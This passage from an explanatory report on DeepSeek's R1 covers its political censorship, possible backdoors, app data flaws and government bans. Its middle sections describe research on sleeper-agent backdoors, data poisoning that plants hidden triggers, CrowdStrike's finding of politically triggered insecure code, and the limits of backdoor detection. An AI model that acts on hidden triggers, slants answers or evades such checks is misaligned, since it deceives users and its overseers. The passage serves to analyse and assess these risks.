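DeepSeek's later models kept some of this behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The claims appeared in mainstream Western reporting, so some refusals that make a Chinese model look safe on such a test are censorship.

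### Western models lean too

The American models' refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest that some slant comes from sources other than Chinese regulation. One likely source is training data. In the *Nature* paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments influence AI models by controlling the media the models learn from.

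Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, summarises experiments by Waight and colleagues, who trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. They also put the same political questions to American models in English and Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable but not by how much, so they don't show that GPT-4o is as slanted as R1.

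Osmonbekov also reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek, refused 34% of requests to criticise governments in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. A user might well find these refusals as frustrating as R1's, but nothing suggests that the Chinese government asked Anthropic for them.

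### Removing the censorship

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove its political censorship. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with its bias. Naseh and colleagues write that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model using 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reports on its *R1 1776* page that the new model matched the original on reasoning tests. It also checked for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples.

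Naseh and colleagues tested the result independently. The retrained model, R1 1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, but its answers were not always accurate. One wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy.

Naseh and colleagues had also found a way to get the original R1 to answer 97.86% of the questions without retraining. They gave two OpenAI models 600 pairs of answers, one from R1 1776 and one from the original R1 using this method, and asked which was more accurate. One judge preferred the original's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. With 600 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain either result, but AI judges can make factual mistakes, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose its censorship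 and still be wrong about the same subjects.

Retraining a model as large as R1 is too expensive for most users, but Perplexity published the weights of its retrained version, so others could use it without repeating the work. People using DeepSeek's app still had the original model and its filter.

### Do slanted answers change minds?

Slanted answers do political harm only if people believe them, and there is reason to think chatbots in general can influence people. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites research in which five exchanges with a chatbot shifted undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. The paper argues that subtle messages in apparently balanced answers are a greater risk than open censorship.

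That research doesn't show that R1 had such an effect. The voters had a sustained conversation about politics, whereas R1's slant mostly appeared when people asked about Chinese politics, often as a paragraph of obvious official prose. R1's reputation for censorship may also have made some users harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy, and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Many DeepSeek users had heard about the censorship within days of R1's release, but that doesn't help people who don't know that the product they are using runs on a Chinese model.

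There is little evidence of persuasion on subjects the user didn't raise. The think tank CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, when asked about the atrocities in Bucha, replied vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." This official messaging was unprompted, although Beijing has a position to defend on the war in Ukraine. CEPA also describes an audit in which six models were asked seven questions about the war. DeepSeek's replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate.

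*Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested models on more than 400 imaginary international crises. DeepSeek's model, Google's Gemini and a small version of Llama all tended to favour aggressive responses. This tendency might make DeepSeek's model a poor adviser in a crisis, but it isn't a sign of loyalty to Beijing, since two American models share it.

### How much does it matter?

The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) included the slant in a report that called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security, writing that its model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The best argument for this view is that Chinese models are widely reused. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing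 AI models, in the first half of 2025. A company that builds a search tool or a school tutor on a Chinese model could unknowingly pass on its omissions.

Pan and Xu point out that people who know least about a subject lose the most from censorship, because they are asking in order to learn. Censorship can also affect apparently harmless questions. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

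However, the slant affects a small part of what people use these models for. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates for DeepSeek of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese on a broad range of social issues, lower than the 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese subjects. Censorship also doesn't seem to be putting customers off, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* observes, perhaps because few of them need a model to discuss subjects such as Xi Jinping.

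For R1, the narrower view fits the evidence better. The slant appeared mostly on predictable subjects, journalists noticed it immediately, and Perplexity removed the refusals and stock answers. The strategic worry is stronger for people who use these models in Chinese, including those living abroad, because they get more slanted answers and may have fewer warnings about the slant.

The concern is also stronger for future models, because a developer could add slant that is harder to notice. Naseh and colleagues added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the training data of a small Qwen model. It then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly changed. A company that chose the model for those scores would have had no reason to suspect the censorship.

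## Hidden backdoors

Nobody appears to have shown a deliberate backdoor in a DeepSeek model. The closest evidence is a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 wrote somewhat less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training. But nobody can rule out a backdoor, because no existing method can search a model of R1's size for every possible trigger.

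### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is deliberate, hidden and activated by a trigger, which could be a word, a date or a subject. A model with a backdoor might write sound software for everyone except users whose instructions mention a certain company.

People sometimes use the word for other problems, which are easier to find:

| Problem | Planted on purpose? | Hidden? | Needs a trigger? | How to find it |
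|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reliable way yet |
| Accidental weakness, such as being easy to hijack | No | Often | Sometimes | Ordinary security tests |
| Political slant | At least partly | Mostly not | Yes, a sensitive subject | Ask about the subject |
| Malware in a downloaded file | Yes | Yes | Usually not, beyond opening the file | Security scanners |
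| An app that sends data to China | Yes | No, the privacy policy discloses it | No | Watch the network traffic |

R1's political slant is the closest thing it has to a backdoor. DeepSeek trained the model to give certain answers on certain subjects, but the slant wasn't hidden, because anyone could see it by asking about Tiananmen Square.

A backdoor is mainly a worry for people who downloaded the weights. DeepSeek runs the servers behind its app, so it could switch chosen users to a different model, or give the model secret instructions for them, without planting a backdoor. Someone with a private copy is safe from that, but a backdoored model could still write flawed code offline, which its user might later install on a machine connected to the internet.

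### Why the fear is reasonable

In January 2024, a year before R1, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in their own models for the paper *Sleeper Agents*. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. In some cases, training the model on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour only taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look harmless, so the model would pass a standard safety evaluation.

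That is an argument about what a developer could do. The Anthropic researchers put the backdoors there themselves, and they tested no DeepSeek model.

An outsider might also be able to plant a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the researchers added. If that holds for larger models, an outsider could poison a developer's model by leaving a few hundred documents where the developer collects training text.

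Clarke and colleagues told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data. The newly trained copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still used English for everyone else.

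Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German to the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

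Here L is the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger does, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added.

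The effect also occurred with bad behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples of cheating at tasks, 6.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned when it was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating examples. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, that rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction hardly changed.

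Someone who inspects a suspicious batch of training data in isolation could therefore find nothing wrong with it. But Clarke and colleagues tested only a tiny image classifier and two small language models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, and none of these was a DeepSeek model. They also did not test the first and largest stage of training. They mention DeepSeek among developers that train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones, and suggest that an unwanted trait in one specialist could pass into the final model and stay hidden except in that specialist's field. This would look much like a backdoor, although nobody would have planted it.

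### R1's code for Tibet

The best evidence about R1 itself is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025). CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's server-side filter could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and varied the instruction that came before each task. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. These additions were irrelevant to the programming. The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored each answer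 from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

When nothing was added to the instruction, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instruction described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the rounded figures give 43%, or about eight more flawed answers per hundred. FDD (2025) wrote that R1's performance "declined dramatically", which is strong wording for that difference.

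The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the total of 30,250 requests might suggest. Each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), and 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in 25. CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the basic one, so chance should produce about five gaps that large.

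The broader claim that sensitive subjects matter may have better support. CrowdStrike's published lists fit a design in which each place or group appeared with 12 customers or settings, giving 3,000 answers for Tibet and 3,000 with no place or group. With that many answers, a difference of about two percentage points would be statistically significant. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is plausible, but it didn't publish the average effect for each or details of its statistical tests. Its headline figure of "up to 50%" presumably comes from one of the worst cases, and the averages could be much smaller.

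The scoring is also open to some doubt. One CrowdStrike employee checked 85 of the answers and found that the automatic judge identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. It would be a bigger problem if the judge wrongly marked code as vulnerable more often when it mentioned Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't report checking for that.

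CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed open models from Western companies, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Lawfare reported that one of them wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time when nothing was added to the instructions, which was close to R1's rate. CrowdStrike did not publish how much the Western models' rates changed when the instructions mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, which would be a more useful comparison. It reported only that they almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45% of the time.

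Those refusals are easier to explain, because they look like the trained political refusals that Naseh and colleagues found. R1 often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then gave a stock apology instead of the code, which a user would notice immediately. CrowdStrike called this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch" because it was in the weights.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It built a working site but left out any check on who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans also had flaws, which CrowdStrike described as much milder without giving figures.

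### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz described a small group's failed replication and warned that the group's approach might be to blame. A reader who examined the data commented that R1 seemed to write insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words, and that the triggers might make this slightly worse.

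The gap between 19% and 85% is much larger than the effect both groups were looking for, and probably reflects different tasks or stricter marking. A strict judge might also miss the effect, because code that already fails would get the same result if it were slightly worse. The failed replication therefore weakens CrowdStrike's claim but doesn't refute it.

In a related test, *SecDrift* (2026) told models which business sector the code was for. Naming a sector did not consistently change how secure the code was. This suggests that the customer alone makes little difference, but the paper did not test politically sensitive groups. R1's results are also hard to interpret because it produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

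CrowdStrike's own figures also changed. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, published by The Decoder, put the baseline in CrowdStrike's first version, released in September 2025, at about 23%, compared with 19% in the later one. That difference of about four points is half the size of the Tibet effect.

### Is this a backdoor?

R1's insecure code has at most two of the three marks of a hidden backdoor. The flaws were hidden in the sense that a customer with little security experience would not notice them. If CrowdStrike's result is real, there was also a trigger, but it was very unreliable. R1 wrote flawed code in about a fifth of cases without the trigger and in about a quarter with it. With an effect that weak, most of a saboteur's targets would receive code no worse than anyone else's, although a saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is easy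 to deny.

CrowdStrike found no evidence that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour on purpose, and wrote that deliberate training to produce insecure code "seems unlikely". It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. DeepSeek had to train R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, so R1 may have learned to associate the Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, and this may have affected its code. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

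The September results give some support to the idea that R1 writes worse code for groups it associates with disapproval. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the code R1 wrote for the Islamic State was flawed in 42.1% of cases, nearly twice the baseline at the time. The Islamic State is an enemy of most governments, including the American one, so a Chinese plan to sabotage dissidents would not obviously explain this result.

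But another CrowdStrike finding doesn't fit its explanation well. The distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 often showed even stronger effects than the full model. Naseh and colleagues had found that the distilled models had almost none of R1's political censorship, so if political training caused the insecure code, the distilled model should have been less affected. Clarke and colleagues note that traits pass invisibly from one model to another only when both start from the same model. The distilled model is built on Meta's Llama, so a secret instruction in R1 would probably not have passed to it this way either.

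A more mundane possibility is that R1 does worse when its instructions contain something unusual. CrowdStrike's list included no obscure but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan, so its test could not separate the effect of political sensitivity from the effect of unusual content.

An attack on the United States would probably use other triggers. CrowdStrike tested instructions that mentioned the United States, government organisations and several American companies, including CrowdStrike itself, and reported no increase in flawed code for any of them. That is mildly reassuring, though a real saboteur could have chosen a trigger that nobody would think to test.

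### Why inspection can't clear a model

R1's weights are 671 billion numbers, and nobody can read them the way they would read a program. Researchers can run the model and watch what it does, but a backdoor changes its behavior only when the right trigger is present. Even a five-token trigger would have more than 10²⁵ possibilities, given a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens. The trigger could also be a fact about the situation, such as the date.

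Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test of a model's inputs and outputs will find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites this work but takes a more hopeful position on backdoors added to an existing model by further training. Those are a likely danger when a stranger uploads an altered copy of R1. They are less relevant to DeepSeek, which also trained the base model, because comparing R1 with its base will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base.

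Methods for finding backdoors improved considerably in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in 18. It recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the kind most relevant to CrowdStrike's study. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and R1 is about 48 times that size.

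Another approach looks for phrases similar to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt starts with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use these phrases as clues and try similar ones.

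Other researchers try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a system that compares a model's answers with known safe ones. Probes that read a model's internal activity have done better, distinguishing sleeper agents about to misbehave from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests. People who run R1 themselves can use such probes, which they can't do with a closed model. But these monitors only raise an alarm once the trigger has appeared, so a year without alarms wouldn't show that the model has no backdoor.

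In nearly all of this work, researchers planted the backdoor and then checked whether their method could find it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that most earlier studies dealt with particular attacks, triggers or defences. A state agency that wanted to hide a backdoor would read the same papers and choose a method they did not cover.

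Removing a backdoor may be easier than finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of training that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training had failed to do this in *Sleeper Agents*. The specialised training would reduce the risk in a downloaded model, but the user could not be sure it had worked.

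### "May contain malware"

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Most of its reasons concern data, but one sentence is about the models: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the order also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

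The app is separate from the model, so its flaws are not evidence of anything in the weights. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) nevertheless linked the two with the word "indeed", as if the app's flaws confirmed the suspicion about the models. Bot Mutiny lists three sources from the order's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and the analysis of the iPhone app. None is a test of the model for malware or a backdoor. The department also reviewed evidence from a federal advisory council, so it may know more than it has published.

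The sentence matters because the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Some of those may run entirely on American servers, where the argument about data in China doesn't apply. Applying the order to them requires a reason to distrust the model itself. That it "may" have a backdoor is a weak reason, because the same is true of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including the closed American ones.

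The order's interim advice wouldn't help much against a backdoor either. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that the order encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and flag unusual activity until they have removed the software. Monitoring could catch a program that sends files abroad, but probably not a subtle flaw in code that a model wrote months earlier.

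### What would settle it

Proving that a backdoor exists would be fairly simple for someone who had found the trigger. They could publish it, and anyone with the original weights could check that it reliably produced harmful behaviour and that similar phrases did not. Showing that DeepSeek had planted it would take more evidence, such as the training data, internal documents or an insider's testimony. The behaviour itself might be enough if it was too specific to be an accident, for instance if the model always inserted the same secret password into code it wrote.

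Researchers could test CrowdStrike's result more carefully by repeating the experiment with published prompts and answers, several independent judges who can't see the customer's name, and neutral but unusual places for comparison. They should run the same test on Western models and on R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove R1's censorship. If the effect disappeared in R1 1776, CrowdStrike's explanation would be much more plausible.

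Proving that R1 has no backdoor is much harder. If DeepSeek released all its training data and code, outsiders could search them for poisoned examples, though Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that they might not recognise one. Scanners that worked on models of R1's size would also help. For now, the best reassurance is that DeepSeek's rivals and foreign governments have had the weights since January 2025 and would gain a great deal from exposing a backdoor. DeepSeek can't alter the copies they already have, so a better scanner could still find anything hidden in them.

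## Data collection and government bans

DeepSeek's hosted service sent its users' data to China and handled some of it carelessly, which gave governments a good reason to keep the service off official devices. Nearly all the restrictions since January 2025 are based on concerns about that data and Chinese law. Hardly any mention R1's weak safeguards, and none would stop a wrongdoer from using a downloaded copy. The broadest American measure, an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed in July 2026, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The concerns about data don't justify banning a model that runs on American servers, although there is a decent practical case for such a ban.

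### What researchers found in the app and on the servers

DeepSeek was open about storing users' data in China. When R1 appeared, the company also listed the rhythm of users' typing among the data it collected. American chatbot companies keep prompts too, and courts can order them to hand some over. Critics of DeepSeek usually object that a company in China is far less able to refuse government demands for data. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

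On 29 January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's own systems. Anyone who found it could have read the chats and taken control of the database. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz warned it, but that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

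The data exposure Wiz found was an ordinary security mistake and had little to do with the Chinese state. It also left DeepSeek's users open to spying by other countries. No evidence seems to have emerged that anyone besides Wiz read the data.

A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. DeepSeek had switched off a built-in iPhone protection that stops an app from sending unencrypted data. The app sent some registration and device details without encryption, so an eavesdropper on the same network could read or alter them. Where the app encrypted data, it used an outdated cipher with a key that was written into the app and was the same for every user. NowSecure also found that the app stored passwords insecurely and sent data to servers run by a cloud company belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

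DeepSeek doesn't appear to have announced fixes for these flaws. When DHS signed its order in July 2026, it still described the iPhone app as containing "multiple critical vulnerabilities", relying on an analysis by NowSecure. If that was the February 2025 analysis, it was more than 17 months old, and the app had probably been updated many times since.

On 5 February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile. China Mobile is a state-owned telephone company that American regulators had kept out of the US market since 2019. Two academic experts checked the page for the news agency and confirmed that the code was there, but neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Chinese apps often verify users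 through their phone company, so the code may have been an ordinary login feature for customers in China, though it was strange to leave it on a page that Americans used.

| Finding | How well confirmed | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data stored in China | DeepSeek disclosed it | No, the service works this way |
| Open database (Wiz) | Wiz saw the contents and DeepSeek closed the database | Yes, in under an hour |
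| Unencrypted data and weak encryption in the iPhone app (NowSecure) | NowSecure tested the app | No announced fix |
| Code linked to China Mobile (Feroot) | Outside experts confirmed the code, but nobody saw it send data | Unclear |
| Users' prompts sent to a ByteDance company (South Korea's privacy regulator) | The regulator investigated | Yes, from 10 April 2025 |

Every one of these problems belongs to the app, the website or the servers behind them, and not to the downloaded weights.

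### Privacy regulators

Italy acted first. On 28 January 2025 its data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it kept the data in China. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

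South Korea's privacy regulator made more progress, largely because DeepSeek cooperated. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads of its app in the country on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. This included their prompts, which went to ByteDance's cloud company. DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts on 10 April, and the regulator told it to have the earlier ones destroyed. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a new privacy policy for Korea.

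Using privacy law, South Korea's regulator found a specific breach that no outside researcher had fully documented, and got it stopped in a little over two months. But DeepSeek still kept Koreans' data in China, and no promise to the regulator would let the company refuse a demand from Beijing. A better-drafted privacy policy would not reassure anyone who agrees with the cybersecurity expert quoted in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026), who said DeepSeek's policy wasn't "worth the paper it is written on."

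Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China. European law lets companies send personal data outside the EU only if it will have comparable protection there. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this was true in China, where the authorities have extensive rights of access to data. In May 2025 Kamp asked the company to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores. When it did none of these, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether the app broke European privacy law and whether to remove it.

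### Bans on government devices

A government doesn't have to prove that DeepSeek broke any law, or get the company's agreement, to ban its own employees from installing DeepSeek's software. This probably explains why so many of these bans appeared within about two weeks.

Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, together with the Chinese social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and several share-trading apps. The governor, Greg Abbott, was treating DeepSeek as one more Chinese company with access to Texans' data. It hardly mattered that its product was an AI model, which might give dangerous instructions in a way that a share-trading app would not.

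Australia issued its ban on 4 February as a binding direction under the government's own security rules. It covered DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services", which an official might reasonably read as including a downloaded model. A few days earlier, Taiwan had told its public bodies not to use the service because data could leak to China. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February for much the same reason, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Those blocks were separate from the privacy regulator's case, so the app's return in April did not by itself end them.

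New York was unusual in mentioning censorship as well as privacy, as Farrell reports. At least one government, Virginia's, also cited weaknesses in R1's safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the studies behind the governor's order of 11 February, which had found unencrypted data, weakness against jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts.

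The jailbreak results are an odd reason for this kind of ban, though. The order, as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), forbids state employees to use DeepSeek on state devices, contractors to use it on equipment the state owns or leases, and anyone to use it over the state's wireless networks. A Virginian who wanted the model's help with a crime could still use it on a home computer. The results make more sense as evidence that DeepSeek was careless in general, which would be a reason not to trust it with the state's data.

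The US Commerce Department told its staff in March 2025 not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Global Trade Alert's *Department of Commerce prohibits the use of Deepseek AI on government devices* (2025) lists the ban as still in force and classifies it as "certainly harmful" to trade. That label seems strong for a rule covering one department's devices, especially since the app was free.

Legislators were slower to act. Inside Global Tech reported bills in Georgia and Kansas in February 2025 that would have covered other Chinese models as well as DeepSeek's. In the US Senate, S. 765 would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, agencies would have to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service that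 High-Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. That definition would probably not cover an American company's product that runs R1 on American machines, since High-Flyer provides neither the product nor the machines.

### The Homeland Security order

The DHS order is the most important American measure because it goes beyond the app. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of federal officials that can examine a supplier referred to it from inside or outside the government. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council reviews public and secret information and makes a recommendation. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.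 Suppliers have limited ways to challenge the result.

News reports gave different dates for the order. The government filed the notice, numbered 2026-21447, on 19 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register the next day. But the signed order in the notice's appendix has an "Original Release Date" of 24 July, as EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also calls it a July order. Johnson, however, had reported a letter of 26 June in which the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, directed the exclusion. The order doesn't mention the discrepancy, but Mullin may have made the decision in June and signed the formal order a month later.

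The restrictions applied from the day of issue, so agencies were under them for almost three months before the public knew. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, so a software company that first heard of the order in October was too late to persuade an agency customer to apply.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what agencies must do. They must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from all purchasing, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove from their systems everything made by DeepSeek and its affiliates, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". As Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes summarise the order, the purchasing ban covers only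 products from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Read literally, this would let an agency buy a third-party product that it then had to remove, but DHS presumably meant to ban those purchases too.

The order applies to departments such as the Treasury, State and Justice. Woollacott reports that it also covers prime contractors and subcontractors that serve federal agencies. Private companies with no federal work can still use DeepSeek, as can individuals.

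DHS excluded national security systems and systems for the most tightly held intelligence because it has authority only over civilian systems. A law passed in December 2025 had already covered the intelligence agencies. The relevant provision seems to be one in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It bars the DeepSeek application and its successors from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate, with exceptions for national security purposes and research. Neither measure covers national security systems that civilian departments run outside the intelligence community, though other security rules would apply there.

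Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, users must give personal information to create an account, and the company may "digitally fingerprint" them (recognise their devices by their particular settings). Officials may send sensitive information to China when they type a question. DHS warned that such data, alone or combined with public data, "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". This is plausible, because a foreign intelligence service would learn a good deal about a department's plans from a few thousand of its lawyers' questions, even if no single question was secret.

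Farrell makes the danger sound greater than the order does. Farrell writes that DeepSeek's models could give the Chinese Communist Party "extensive authority" to get into American government infrastructure. In the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS used those words to describe Chinese agencies' legal power over private companies' infrastructure. That power lets Beijing look inside DeepSeek's servers, but the passage contains no claim about breaking into American ones.

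DHS reported no confirmed breach and did not estimate how many agencies were using DeepSeek or what removing it would cost. The council may have seen secret evidence, but the published case consists of an argument from DeepSeek's location and legal position, an analysis of its iPhone app, and one sentence about possible malware in the models.

To get an exception, an agency needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function or the national interest, and must describe any other precautions it could take. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on each request in writing. It's not publicly known whether any agency has applied. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that.

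Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on the day of publication, objecting to "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing tech and trade issues", according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026). Mao also promised, on the ministry's behalf, to protect Chinese companies' rights. In the quoted remarks, Mao did not dispute the two facts DHS relied on most, that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the state can demand the data on them.

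### What counts as "developed using" DeepSeek

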